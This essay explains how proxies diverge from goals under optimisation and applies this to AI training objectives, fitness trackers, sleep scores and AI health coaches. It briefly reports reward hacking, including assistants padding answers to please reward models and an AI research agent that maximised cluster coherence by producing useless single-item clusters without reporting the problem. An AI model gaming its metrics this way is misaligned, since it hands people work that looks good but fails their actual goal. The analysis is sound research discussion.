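# Proxies mistaken for goals in AI products: metrics taken for results and generated text taken for thought

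## What a proxy is and how it comes apart from its goal

A person buys a step counter to get healthier. Health is hard to observe from day to day because it depends on sleep, diet, blood pressure, mood and much else, and some of it shows only after decades. Steps are easy to count, so the person aims for 10,000 a day. That is probably sensible for someone who used to spend every evening on the sofa. It is less sensible when they are 900 steps short at 11:40 p.m. and pace the kitchen on a sore ankle to reach the target.

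In this example, health is the *goal*, meaning what the user or maker of a product finally wants, whether or not anyone can measure it. The step count is a *proxy*, something easier to measure, record or produce that stands in for the goal. The philosopher Sven Neth gives other examples in *Against Proxy Optimization*, including test scores for education, GDP for welfare, and citation counts for good research. People have decent reasons for using proxies, since the goal is often too complicated to measure and a rough number may be better than none.

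The useful evening walk and the kitchen pacing differ in *optimisation pressure*, which is how hard a person, firm or algorithm pushes to raise the proxy. Someone who glances at the step count on Sundays applies very little. An employer who gives a prize to the ten staff with the highest counts applies more. An algorithm that tries thousands of reminder schedules and keeps the one that yields the most steps applies even more.

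In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, remarked that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone uses it for control. In the same decade the American psychologist Donald Campbell made a similar point about social indicators, including school tests. He argued that the more a society uses a number to make decisions, the more people will corrupt the number, and the more the number will distort the activity it was supposed to monitor. The wording most people now know as Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 article on audit in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her version is more absolute than Goodhart's "will tend to", and the mathematics at the end of this section mostly supports his weaker wording.

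### Four ways the link breaks

None of these sayings explains why a proxy would stop tracking its goal. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, which often occur together.

The mildest kind is *regressional*. Almost any proxy is the goal plus some error, so picking the highest scores selects for both. A sleep app that shows a user their best night of the year will tend to show a night when the sensor read too high. If sleep quality and sensor error both follow a bell curve, and each accounts for half the variance in the scores, then a night that scores 20 points above average was, on expectation, only about 10 points above average. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting a basketball team on height alone. Manheim and Garrabrant rightly regard this effect as unavoidable for any inexact measure, but it is less serious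 than that sounds. The top-scoring night is still likely to have been a good one, and anyone who knows roughly how noisy the sensor is can adjust the score downwards to account for it.

*Extremal* failure occurs when a relationship that holds in the range where it was observed stops holding outside that range. The designers may have fitted a straight line to a curve, the world may behave differently past some threshold, or the measuring instrument may become inaccurate, as when a wind gauge reads too low in a gale. A language app may find that users who practise for twenty minutes a day learn more than users who practise for ten. Its makers can infer very little from that about a user who practises for five hours to stay on top of a leaderboard. *Embedded Agency* points out that the change can be sudden, which makes it harder to foresee than ordinary noise.

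In *causal* failure, the proxy and the goal are correlated, but raising the proxy does not advance the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of a chat assistant whose informative answers tend to be long. A system that learns to score answers may then learn to treat length as a sign of quality, and an assistant under pressure to score well will write longer answers that are no better. The crudest case is a teacher who changes grades in the records. Manheim and Garrabrant call this metric manipulation, and it matters a great deal for products that generate text.

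The *adversarial* mechanism requires a second party with its own aims. For example, a seller on a shopping site buys five-star reviews, and the site's rating then reflects the seller's budget. In the standard story, British authorities in colonial India supposedly paid a bounty for dead cobras, and some people responded by breeding cobras. The story may well not be true, and Manheim and Garrabrant hedge it too. Campbell's law mostly belongs under this mechanism, since it concerns people who know about the number and have something to gain from it.

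The distinctions matter in practice because a fix for one kind of failure may not help with another. A better sensor reduces regressional error but does nothing about bought reviews, and warning users about extreme values doesn't reduce padding in a chat assistant's answers.

### In the head, in the firm, in the algorithm

The four mechanisms describe what happens to the numbers, but not who substituted the proxy for the goal. In a consumer product, at least three parties could have done so.

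People who use a measure can forget that it is a stand-in and treat it as the goal itself, which business research calls *surrogation*. For example, a manager whose job is to make customers more satisfied may gradually come to believe that the score on the satisfaction survey *is* customer satisfaction. Willie Choi, Gary Hecht and William Tayler coined the term in *Lost in Translation* (2012), an experimental study of managers' decisions. Managers who were given a strategy and a measure of it tended to choose whatever raised the measure, even when that worked against the strategy. Tying their pay to the measure made this worse.

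Greed does not explain the managers' tendency, which persisted when the experimenters removed the incentive and when they changed it so that chasing the measure left the managers worse off. Choi, Hecht and Tayler's explanation is that people unknowingly replace a hard question ("is the strategy working?") with an easy one ("is the number up?"). Paying people on several measures of the same strategy instead of one weakened the effect. A later experiment by Paul Black and colleagues (2021) found that showing managers a measure was enough to cause surrogation, even without pay tied to it, which makes the effect relevant to the design of dashboards and watch faces.

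*Value capture* is the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's term for what happens when a simplified, usually numerical version of a person's rich values replaces them. It is related to surrogation and easy to confuse with it. A runner with a surrogation problem still wants to be fit but mistakes weekly mileage for fitness, while a runner whose values an app has captured now wants the mileage itself. Correcting the mistake may be enough to help the first runner, but the second isn't mistaken about what the number means.

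The targets a company sets for its teams have to be things it can count. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, point to the big recommendation platforms, which have mostly optimised *engagement metrics*, or counts of use, such as clicks and watch time. Firms can fall into surrogation as people do. Michael Harris and William Tayler (2019) read the Wells Fargo scandal this way: the bank's strategy was to build long-term relationships with customers, its metric was the number of products sold to each one, and staff pursued the metric in place of the strategy until they were committing account fraud. But a firm can also choose a metric knowingly. If its final goal is advertising revenue, watch time is a good proxy for that. For the firm, the proxy has not diverged from the goal, because the user's goal was never the target. *The Problem with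 Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) accordingly puts part of the blame on current business practices and the online environment, and not only on the algorithms.

The last place is an algorithm's training objective, where nobody's beliefs are involved. Developers cannot give a learning system what they want directly, so they give it a score built from human ratings, labels written by another AI, or automatic checks. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls the score misspecified whenever it ranks outputs in a different order from the true objective. Early in training, a high score usually goes with real quality. With further optimization, the system moves towards kinds of output that were rare in the scorer's training data, where the score starts to track superficial features.

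*AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes an AI research agent assigned to improve a system that sorts items into a hierarchy of clusters. Its metric was how coherent the clusters were. The agent raised coherence simply by allowing more and more clusters, until the deeper levels of the hierarchy collapsed into clusters of a single item each, which are perfectly coherent but useless. The team added a limit on the number of levels and a further metric for usability. Even so, in 15 runs and more than 150 iterations, the agent never met all three usability criteria at once. The team concluded that the criteria conflict, so no amount of tuning would have helped. A human analyst might have reported this problem, but the agent took the metric as given and kept iterating.

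### Measuring, recording and generating

Proxies also differ in how a product makes them. Some products, like the step counter, use a sensor or a quiz to turn part of the goal into a number, and the usual problem is what the number leaves out. Others keep a record, such as a log of the days on which someone opened an app or a transcript of a meeting. A record can be completely accurate and still be only a proxy, since even a flawless transcript does not by itself teach anything to someone who skipped the meeting.

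Generative products produce the very thing that people used to accept as evidence of the goal. A competent essay was once fairly good evidence that its writer had thought about the subject, because apart from copying or paying somebody, there were few other ways to get one. Now a language model can supply the essay directly. Like a teacher changing a student's grades, this raises the proxy without touching the process that used to produce it. The essay may be excellent, but readers can no longer learn much about the writer from it.

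Using a tool this way is a form of *cognitive offloading*, which means handing a mental task, such as remembering or composing, to a tool. People have done this for a long time, with shopping lists for example, and it is mostly harmless. Whether it does harm depends on the goal. Someone who needs a polite letter to the landlord has reached the goal once the letter exists. A student who is learning how to build an argument needs to practise building one. The finished text is only a proxy for that practice, so the same product that serves the letter writer well can leave the student having learned nothing.

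### What happens to the things nobody counts

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a small mathematical model of how a proxy can diverge from its goal. The model applies well beyond AI.

We can describe the state of the world with *n* numbers, one for each feature that a person cares about. Each feature has a minimum value. The person's true utility rises with every feature, but the proxy depends on only some of them. A cost function, which also rises with every feature, limits which combinations are feasible, so past some point, increasing one feature means reducing another. A machine, firm or person then raises the proxy step by step until it can go no higher.

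Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if this process converges, it does so with every feature missing from the proxy at its minimum. If one of those features were still above its minimum, lowering it slightly would free some resources without changing the proxy, which doesn't depend on that feature. Using those resources to increase a feature the proxy does count would raise the proxy, so the process could not yet have reached the proxy's maximum. The proof doesn't assume that the machine is malicious or even that the proxy is poorly chosen.

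Their example is a content feed with four features: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being extremely hard, so the designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. An even split would give each feature 5, for a total of 20. Maximising the proxy gives revenue and engagement quality about 7.1 each and the other two nothing, for a total of about 14.1. In the simulation, which starts from a feed with high diversity and well-being, utility rises, levels off, and then falls below its starting point. The same happens whichever two features the designers choose.

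An uncounted feature can fall to its floor without causing overall harm, though. The feature may not matter much, or gains elsewhere may make up for the loss. Neth gives a two-feature example that shows both outcomes.

Let the features be *x* and *y*, say happiness and beauty, neither of which can go below zero. True utility is *x* + *y*. The constraint is 2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20, so each extra unit of either feature uses up twice as much of the limit as the one before. The best feasible point has both at about 3.32, for a total of about 6.64. But suppose nobody can measure beauty, and the proxy is *x* alone. Maximizing *x* means setting *y* to zero, which lets 2^*x* reach 19, so *x* and true utility are both about 4.25.

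Start from (3, 3), with utility 6. Some slack remains in the budget, so *x* can at first grow to about 3.58 with no loss of *y*, and utility climbs to 6.58. Someone watching at this stage would conclude that the proxy works. After that, *x* can grow only at the expense of *y*:

| *x* | *y* | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 3 | 6.00 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| 4.00 | 2 | 6.00 |
| 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
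| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

The last full unit of beauty buys less than a tenth of a unit of happiness, and the optimiser takes the deal anyway. (The model leaves the route open, and this is just one possible path. The end point is the same for all of them.)

If the optimiser starts from (2, 2) instead, where utility is 4, it ends up in the same corner, where utility is 4.25, a slight improvement. The proxy, the optimisation pressure and the final state are the same in both cases, so whether optimising did harm depends on how high utility was at the start.

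This example is awkward for Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's account of when harm is guaranteed. Their condition, *compactness*, concerns the set of states that reach a given level of utility and satisfy the resource constraint, ignoring the floors. For every level, this set must be closed and bounded, where bounded means that moving far enough in any direction either exceeds the available resources or drops utility below that level. They prove that compactness holds exactly when maximising a proxy can reduce utility by any amount, provided that the floor of an uncounted feature is low enough. In the example, if beauty could fall to −10, the optimiser would raise *x* to 4.32 and leave a total of about −5.7.

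Neth's two objections both seem right. The compactness condition is too weak to explain why things get worse when they do. In the example, compactness holds, but beauty can't fall to −10 because it stops at zero, and that floor protects anyone who starts from (2, 2). The condition is also too strong, because it rules out every utility function with a worst possible level. If we put *x* + *y* through a sigmoid, which maps any number to one between 0 and 1, the states keep the same order and the optimiser ends up in the same corner. Yet compactness now fails, because every state has utility of at least zero and the set of feasible states has no lower limit. It would be strange if proxies could only do damage when there is no limit to how bad things can get.

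Neth offers two conditions instead. *Minimal Balance* requires that in every best feasible state, at least one uncounted feature is above its floor. If so, maximising the proxy can never lead to the best state, though it may still lead to a large improvement. *Actual Balance* requires that some uncounted feature is above its floor today, and that every feasible state with that feature at its floor is worse than today. If so, maximising the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than they are now. This condition holds at (3, 3) and fails at (2, 2), as it should. A product team could apply it without any mathematics by asking whether any value of the headline number could make up for the complete loss of something the dashboard leaves out, such as what users remember a month later.

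He also calculates the loss from this mistake. In the example, the best feasible state is about 2.4 better than the state the proxy leads to, so it would be worth giving up at most that much to find out the true goal and pursue it. Compared with doing nothing, pursuing the proxy loses 1.75 when starting from (3, 3) and gains 0.25 when starting from (2, 2).

As Neth admits, all of this concerns the end of the road. The theorem fixes the destination and is silent on how quickly anyone gets there, and most products never come close to the maximum of anything. The model also covers only proxies that leave something out. A proxy might include every feature and weigh them wrongly, or it might be something that people don't value at all and that merely tends to go with what they do value. (Neth shows that the theorem about floors extends to this last kind.)

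*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) gives a condition under which some proxies that include everything are catastrophic too. Elsewhere, the paper gives its simplest illustration, a railway junction with two trains and four possible switch settings. People value three of the settings at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, which causes a crash, at 0. The machine's values match for the first three, but it values the crash at 1.0. The paper also gives a formula for increasing the pressure gradually, in which raising a parameter *k* shifts probability towards whatever the machine values most. Applied to the junction, starting from equal odds, the formula gives an expected human value of 0.50 with no pressure, 0.49 at *k* = 1, 0.26 at *k* = 10 and less than 0.01 at *k* = 50. The single wrong value hardly matters at first but becomes ruinous as the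 pressure increases. The paper proves that such proxies can exist and can pass a test of overall agreement, which leaves open how often real training would produce one.

### When pushing harder is harmless, useless or harmful

Another line of work leaves out the features and the budget and treats the proxy as the goal plus an error term. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that as we select more strictly for high proxy scores, the effect on the goal depends above all on the *tail* of the error, meaning how quickly very large errors become rare. Human height has a light tail, since nobody is twice as tall as the average, while wealth has a heavy one, since a single billionaire can own more than a whole town.

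The intuition is to look at an astonishingly high score and ask where it came from. If huge errors are much rarer than hugely good options, it probably came from a good option. If huge errors are the more common of the two, the score is mostly error, and stricter selection just finds bigger errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang work through several cases:

| Error | Goal | As selection gets stricter |
|---|---|---|
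| Bell curve | Bell curve | The goal keeps rising |
| Exponential (a middling tail) | Has a ceiling | The goal rises, then levels off |
| Power law (a heavy tail) | Has a ceiling | The goal rises, then falls back to its average without any selection |
| Power law, with the heaviest tail where the goal is worst | No floor | The goal eventually falls without limit |

In the first three rows, the error is independent of the goal. Over-optimising in the third row loses everything gained, which leaves the result about as good as picking options at random. The result can be far worse than random, as in the last row, only if the error depends on the goal, so that the worst options are also the most likely to get wildly inflated scores. Clickbait may be something like this.

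Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call the case in the top row *benign*. Among the very highest scores, the proxy gradually loses its correlation with the goal, so by Strathern's wording it has ceased to be a good measure, but choosing by it still makes things better. With normal distributions, this holds even when error and goal are linked, as long as the goal varies more than the error does. They also construct a heavy-tailed case, again with the two linked, in which the goal falls to its minimum, and falls faster when the tail is *lighter*. The rule that heavy tails are bad and light tails are good is therefore only a decent first guess.

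El-Mhamdi and Hoang offer a rough rule for how selective one can be when choosing by a proxy with heavy-tailed errors. If the correlation between proxy and goal is 0.9, which most product teams would be delighted to have, selecting a group smaller than the top 49 per cent can be counterproductive. At 0.99 the limit is the top 14 per cent, and selecting the top 1 per cent safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. Selection can be much stricter when the errors follow a bell curve, so these strict limits apply only if the tail is heavy.

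The paper also simulates a recommender whose suggestions slowly shift the user's tastes. The measure used to choose the algorithm is calculated as if those tastes were ten times more resistant to drift than they are. Across 100,000 candidate settings, the measure and the goal correlate at 0.8. The setting that scores highest on the measure gets 61,099 on it but only 986 on the goal, where the best setting gets 56,539. The simulation is a toy, as the paper says, but the designers in it make an ordinary mistake by testing on users as they were before the product changed them.

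There is little evidence on whether real errors have heavy tails. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves similar results for the training of chat assistants. True quality can keep rising when the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, but when the error is heavy-tailed, the score can rise very high while quality ends up no better than before training. Kwa and colleagues also tested two open reward models, which are trained to predict human ratings. One scored 30,000 strings of random text, and the other scored random text and 16,000 passages written by a chat model. The scores looked light-tailed on the whole, with one ambiguous result on random text. This is mildly good news, but one model was small and the other only medium-sized, light-tailed scores only suggest light-tailed errors, and Kwa and colleagues expect that in practice the errors are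 not independent of quality.

Maier, Maier and David (2025) are much more pessimistic in *Take Goodhart Seriously*. They argue that the harmful regime is a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because human preferences have so many aspects along which error can grow. They also argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, because nobody can write down the true goal. They don't measure how common the harmful regime is, and the one relevant measurement here is weak evidence against their first claim. The second claim is harder to dismiss, but it is less of an obstacle than it sounds for many everyday products. The makers of a language app can't write down what knowing Spanish consists of, but they can test their users six months later and see whether improving the metric has started to harm learning.

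*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) presents a result called Goldilocks' law. For any amount of information about the true goal, however small, some proxy carrying that much information will improve on the present state of affairs if the system optimising it is weak enough. The paper also proves that a sufficiently capable system maximising such a proxy causes catastrophe unless the proxy carries an astronomical amount of information. An amount of optimisation that is about right lies somewhere between these extremes, and in practice people have to find it by checking how well the system serves the true goal.

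## Fitness trackers, sleep scores and health

The 10,000-step target began as the name of a product. In 1965, shortly after the Tokyo Olympics, the Japanese company Yamasa designed a pedometer called the *manpo-kei*, or "10,000 steps meter", according to *Step Counting* (Bassett, Toth and colleagues, 2016). The number suited a product name. In East Asia it had long been shorthand for plenty, and the Japanese character for it looks a bit like a person walking, as *10,000 steps a day*, from the American Heart Association's Go Red for Women campaign, points out. Amanda Paluch, lead author of the meta-analysis *Daily steps and all-cause mortality* (2022), traces the goal to Japanese marketing and says it has no basis in evidence.

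The 10,000-step target had a health goal behind it, so calling it pure marketing goes slightly too far. The Sasakawa Sports Foundation (2017) credits the target to a research team under Yoshiro Hatano, which started from findings that the average Japanese person took 3,500 to 5,000 steps a day and thought people would be healthier if they took 10,000. Bassett and colleagues also mention a belief at the time that this much walking would be enough to lower the risk of heart disease. But the target doesn't seem to have been based on a study comparing people who walked 6,000, 8,000 and 10,000 steps.

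*Daily steps and health outcomes in adults* (2025), a review in *The Lancet Public Health* led by Melody Ding of the University of Sydney, covers 57 studies that measured steps with a device and then followed people's health. It pools the results of 31 of them. Compared with people who took 2,000 steps a day, those who took 7,000 had a 47 per cent lower risk of death, a 38 per cent lower risk of dementia and a 22 per cent lower risk of depressive symptoms. The risk of death falls more slowly beyond about 5,000 to 7,000 steps. The benefit at 7,000 was "almost identical" to the benefit at 10,000, according to the University of Sydney's *Rethink the 10,000 a day step goal, study suggests* (2025), so someone who has walked 9,100 steps already has nearly all of it.

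Some risks level off as step counts rise, but the risk of type 2 diabetes kept falling in a roughly straight line. It was 14 per cent lower at 7,000 steps, 22 per cent lower at 10,000 and 27 per cent lower at 12,000. Someone mainly worried about diabetes may have a decent reason to keep the old target.

All of these figures come from observational studies, in which nobody was assigned to walk 7,000 steps. People who are already ill tend to walk less, which makes walking look more protective than it is. The review lists this kind of confounding among its limitations, along with the small number of studies for most outcomes. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre adds that most participants were generally healthy, so the findings don't carry over easily to people with chronic conditions. The lack of an intervention matters a lot for a tracker, which is supposed to increase the step count.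 The review describes how people fare who already walk that much, and those who walk more because a watch prompts them may fare differently.

The step count is also less accurate than it looks. Wrist trackers miss steps when the wearer pushes a pushchair, and they add steps when the wearer folds laundry or gestures while talking. Bassett and colleagues describe a comparison in which one model of research sensor averaged 6,743 steps a day at the waist and 9,301 at the wrist. These errors don't matter much to someone comparing this week with last week on the same wrist, but they matter more to someone comparing a wrist count with a threshold from a medical journal.

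### How much of the extra walking reaches health

Trackers get people moving. Bassett and colleagues report that step-counter programmes help inactive people add about 2,500 steps a day. *A Scientific Overview of Smartphone Applications and Electronic Devices for Weight Management* (2019) gives nearly the same figure for pedometers against a control condition, but activity apps added only about 480 steps, which could have been due to chance. Tang, Moore and colleagues (2020), in *Effectiveness of Wearable Trackers on Physical Activity in Healthy Adults*, pooled 12 randomised trials with 1,693 participants and found that wearables raised activity by a little under half a standard deviation. Results varied a good deal between the trials, which lasted 21 weeks on average. In the four trials that also reported weight, the trackers had no significant effect on it.

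Two larger trials show that the link between activity and weight is not always simple. One of them, the IDEA trial, was a 24-month study of about 470 American adults aged 18 to 35 with overweight or obesity. All participants began with a low-calorie diet, more exercise and group counselling. At six months, the standard group started logging diet and activity on a website, while the other group got a wearable with its own web interface (Motevalli, Drenowatz and colleagues, 2025, *Guideline-Based Digital Exercise Interventions for Reducing Body Weight and Fat*). By the end, the standard group had lost 5.9 kg and the wearable group 3.5 kg.

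The wearable group was no more active than the other group. Since activity, the proxy, hadn't gone up, I don't think this was Goodhart's law at work, with people chasing activity and forgetting about their weight.

Fitness, diet and body composition also improved by similar amounts in both groups, so the 2.4 kg difference has no good explanation. Dobbie, Tahrani and colleagues (2021), in *Exercise in Obesity*, suggest that introducing the devices late may have made the result harder to interpret. The trial also compared two ways of keeping a record, so it doesn't show how a wearable affects someone who would otherwise record nothing.

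The TRIPPA trial in Singapore comes closer to that question. Its 800 participants, aged 21 to 65, got either no tracker, a Fitbit, a Fitbit with cash rewards, or a Fitbit with donations to charity. After six months, the cash group had gained the most, 29 minutes a week of moderate to vigorous activity. The rewards then stopped. At twelve months, the people with only a Fitbit were doing 16 minutes a week more than at the start, while the people without a tracker were doing 22 minutes less. Yet neither weight nor blood pressure had improved in any of the Fitbit groups relative to the group without trackers. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci apparently has this trial in mind when she warns about paying people to walk in Scientific American's *Tracking Your Steps and Other Behaviors Isn’t Always the Greatest Idea* (2019). Employees who had received money did worse after the payments stopped than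 those who had never been offered any.

Smaller trials in Dobbie and colleagues' review instead found greater weight loss with trackers, but again activity had little to do with it. Among 48 older adults on a diet and exercise programme, those who also wore an activity monitor lost 8.6 kg, compared with 5.0 kg for the rest, but the monitor hadn't made its wearers more active. In another trial, women with a Fitbit, a food-logging app and phone counselling lost 4.4 kg, compared with 0.5 kg for the control group, though both groups exercised a similar amount. The food log probably accounted for most of that difference. Motevalli and colleagues pooled trials of digital exercise programmes and found that participants were 1.17 kg lighter than controls at the end, with no difference in body-fat percentage.

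Weight is a poor test of a step counter. Moderate exercise alone causes only modest weight loss, and walking could protect the heart or brain without reducing weight. A one-year trial of a few hundred fairly healthy adults would see too few deaths to show whether trackers reduce mortality. The most reasonable guess is that a tracker does real good for someone who goes from 4,000 steps a day to 6,500 and stays there, and much less for someone who goes from 9,000 to 11,500, because extra steps bring more benefit at lower counts. The increase is hard to sustain, and Dobbie and colleagues cite drop-out of more than 30 per cent within six months.

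### What the number does to the wearer

A step count can also affect people without changing how much they walk. Zahrt, Evans and colleagues tested this in *Effects of Wearable Fitness Trackers and Activity Adequacy Mindsets* (2023) by showing some participants false counts. They gave people an Apple Watch for five weeks, with an app that hid the step count for the first week. After that, one group saw its true count, one saw a count cut by 40 per cent, and one saw a count inflated by 40 per cent. A fourth group saw the true count and also watched short videos and did exercises about noticing and valuing everyday activity. The final sample was 162 people, about 40 in each group, after the researchers excluded 45 others, some of whom had guessed the deception.

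People in the second group walked about 7,000 steps a day, so their watches would typically have shown roughly 4,200. The table shows each group's average change from the first week or first visit to the later ones. "Mindset" is how adequate and healthy people thought their activity was, on a seven-point scale. Mental health is on a five-point scale.

| Count shown | Mindset | Mental health | Resting heart rate (beats per minute) | Average blood pressure (mmHg) | Daily steps |
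|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | +0.29 | +0.15 | +0.8 | −2.4 | +211 |
| Cut by 40% | −0.16 | −0.04 | +3.9 | +1.7 | 0 |
| Inflated by 40% | +0.14 | +0.10 | +3.6 | +1.0 | −275 |
| True, plus videos | +0.61 | +0.20 | +0.9 | +1.3 | +166 |

People who saw the reduced count ended up with worse mental health and lower self-esteem than people who saw the true count. They also reported eating more fatty food and less fruit and vegetables, and their heart rate and blood pressure rose relative to the true-count group. None of the groups walked detectably more or less than before, so the wrong number itself seems to have harmed people's health.

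The results for mood and diet are fairly consistent, but the physical ones are shaky. The differences in heart rate and blood pressure only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049 and 0.048), and the study measured many things without adjusting for multiple comparisons. Zahrt and colleagues call all their results preliminary. Heart rate also rose by nearly the same amount in people who saw flattering counts as in people who saw discouraging ones, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that discouragement caused the rise. Some of the truthful group's improvement may have come simply from taking part, since everyone saw a count of some kind after the first week.

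If the finding about mood holds up, the choice of target matters even for people who ignore it when deciding whether to walk. Someone who takes 7,000 steps gets most of the survival benefit, but a watch set to 10,000 shows them every evening that they are 30 per cent short. This is an extrapolation, because the experiment falsified step counts and did not change targets. Zahrt and colleagues mention an earlier experiment that supports this extrapolation. People who saw a less demanding exercise guideline felt better about their activity, which in turn predicted that they would be more active a week later.

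Counting can also make an activity less enjoyable. *The Hidden Cost of Personal Quantification* (2016), by the marketing researcher Jordan Etkin, reports six experiments on colouring, walking and reading. In the first, 105 students coloured in simple shapes for ten minutes. Half of them saw an on-screen count of the shapes they had finished. Nobody set them a target, and their pay did not depend on speed. The students who saw the count coloured 8.7 shapes on average, against 6.9 for the others. They rated their enjoyment at 4.6 out of 7, against 5.1, a difference that just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. They also used fewer colours, and independent raters found their drawings less creative. Creativity here is like the uncounted features in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, which decline once something else is measured.

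Etkin argues that a count draws attention to output, which makes a pastime feel like work. In her other experiments, an interruption without a count reduced enjoyment less, so distraction alone does not explain the effect. Counting also reduced enjoyment less when she had described the reading as work from the start. After she took the counter away, people who had seen it read less than people who had not, and were less likely to choose to continue.

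People need to keep walking for decades to get the benefit, so a tracker that adds steps in March but makes walking feel like a chore by June could leave its owner worse off. But Etkin studied short sessions of activities people already enjoyed. Someone who has always hated exercise has less enjoyment to lose, and in TRIPPA the group given only a Fitbit was still more active than the control group after a year.

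### Sleep scores and the trouble with trying

People can walk more by trying to, but trying to get a good sleep score can lower the score. In 2017 the psychologist Kelly Baron and colleagues described three patients who were preoccupied with tracking their sleep and felt unrested during the day. They named the problem *orthosomnia*, a term now used for an excessive preoccupation with getting perfect sleep.

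In *Orthosomnia*, Pham (2026) explains the mechanism with an older account of insomnia. Falling asleep is partly automatic and depends on low arousal. A worried sleeper pays attention to whether sleep is coming, intends to make it come, and then tries to, all of which keeps the sleeper awake. A tracker can reinforce this cycle by giving a new score every morning. Someone who gets a bad score may go to bed earlier to make up for it, lie awake longer, and get another bad score.

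The sleep score may well be wrong, too. Consumer devices detect sleep better than wakefulness, and they are less consistent at identifying sleep stages. A person can wake up feeling fine and then see a poor score. Trusting the score over the feeling is a clear case of surrogation, since feeling rested was a large part of the goal.

Estimates of how common orthosomnia is are not yet reliable. Jahrami, Trabelsi and colleagues (2024), in *Prevalence of Orthosomnia in a General Population Sample*, surveyed 523 adults and estimated a prevalence of 3.0, 8.6 or 14.0 per cent, depending on the cut-off they used for a questionnaire about anxiety and preoccupation with sleep. To count as a case, a person also had to use a sleep tracker regularly, have symptoms of insomnia, and not have severe general anxiety. The sample had a median age of 21 and was 81 per cent female, so it did not represent the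 general population, despite the paper's title.

A bigger problem is that none of those criteria measures whether the person cares about the tracker's score. At the loosest cut-off, 73 of the 83 people who met the first three conditions also met the fourth. The 14 per cent is therefore close to the share of people who sleep badly and own a tracker, and some of them surely bought the tracker because they slept badly. *Development of a scale for measuring orthosomnia* (Guldbrandsen, Baron and colleagues, 2025) also points out that the questionnaire was not designed to measure orthosomnia and draws on statements by insomnia patients.

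Guldbrandsen and colleagues built a questionnaire about sleep worries that interfere with life and about rigid habits. High scores correlated with perfectionism, health anxiety and effort to sleep. The questionnaire also had questions about tracking devices, but only two of these were related closely enough, so the team dropped that part. Interest in tracking correlated only moderately (0.33 and 0.36) with the other two parts. This suggests that the device often supports a worry the person already had. Pham likewise notes that orthosomnia is not an established disorder and may grow out of perfectionism and similar traits.

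Most users report no such trouble. *Sleep, Health Care–Seeking Behaviors, and Perceptions* (Dion, Porteous and colleagues, 2025) analysed a 2021 survey of 1,200 Canadians, 231 of whom had used a wearable to monitor their sleep. Nearly 45 per cent of these users thought it had helped their sleep, and ten people (4.5 per cent) thought it had done harm. Users also slept about an hour less than other respondents, and anxiety was associated with a larger loss of sleep among users than among non-users. A one-off survey cannot show whether the devices harm sleep or poor sleepers are more likely to use them, and people's impressions of what helped them are not measurements. Still, the findings are consistent with trackers mildly helping many people while making things worse for a small, anxious minority. Pham suggests that this minority take a break from looking at their scores.

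### Coaches that write

Newer products add text to the numbers. Strava, the app for runners and cyclists, writes short workout summaries, and the wearable makers Oura and Whoop offer chat-based advisers. Google began a public preview of a personal health coach for Fitbit in October 2025, running on its Gemini models. *How we are building the personal health coach* (Shwetak Patel and Florence Thng, Google, 2025) describes it as several AI agents working together. One handles the conversation, another fetches the user's sleep and workout data and writes code to analyse it, and a third acts as an expert in a subject such as fitness, where it drafts and revises a training plan.

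*Get a fuller picture with Fitbit's personal health coach* (Thng, 2026) announced that American users would be able to link their medical records, including lab results and medications, to the coach. They would also be able to connect a continuous glucose monitor and ask how a slice of pizza had affected their blood sugar. Google also announced a new Sleep Score and said its devices had become 15 per cent more accurate at identifying sleep stages. Better accuracy will spare some people a false alarm, but it won't do much for users whose problem is checking the score in the first place.

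A generated sentence saying that last night's sleep was shorter than usual adds nothing to the chart beside it. Patel and Thng give a more useful example. A user asks, "Do I get better sleep after exercising?", and the coach picks out the relevant days, compares them and sets the result against the user's normal range, which few people would do by hand. The answer is still only a correlation, since people may exercise on days when they are less busy or have already slept well. A good coach would suggest alternating between exercise and rest for a few weeks to find out.

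Text can also change how people interpret a number. In Zahrt and colleagues' experiment, the videos and exercises improved people's view of their own activity about twice as much as the true count alone did. Those people also came to feel more able to get through everyday tasks, but their mental health improved no more than that of the group given only the count. A coach could plausibly have a similar effect by telling a user with 7,000 steps that they are doing well, though discussing every restless night in detail could have the opposite effect on someone with orthosomnia.

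Google's published account of its testing reports no health outcomes, so it doesn't settle which of these happens. Patel and Thng say the company judges the coach on safety, helpfulness, accuracy, relevance and personalisation, using more than a million human annotations and over 100,000 hours of human evaluation, extended by automatic raters. That is a serious effort, and it should catch bad advice. But the ratings are a proxy for the quality of the advice, and even good advice may not improve anyone's sleep.

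Nestoras Mathioudakis and colleagues (2025) tested an AI programme on health outcomes in *An AI-Powered Lifestyle Intervention vs Human Coaching in the Diabetes Prevention Program*. They randomly assigned 368 adults with prediabetes and overweight or obesity to a programme with human coaches or one run by an app. A participant counted as a success after a year if their long-term blood sugar had stayed below the diabetic range and they had either lost 5 per cent of their weight, lost 4 per cent while exercising at least 150 minutes a week, or lowered their long-term blood sugar by at least 0.2 percentage points. The success rates were 31.7 per cent with the app and 31.9 per cent with human coaches. The app was therefore *noninferior*, meaning it was not worse by more than a margin set in advance.

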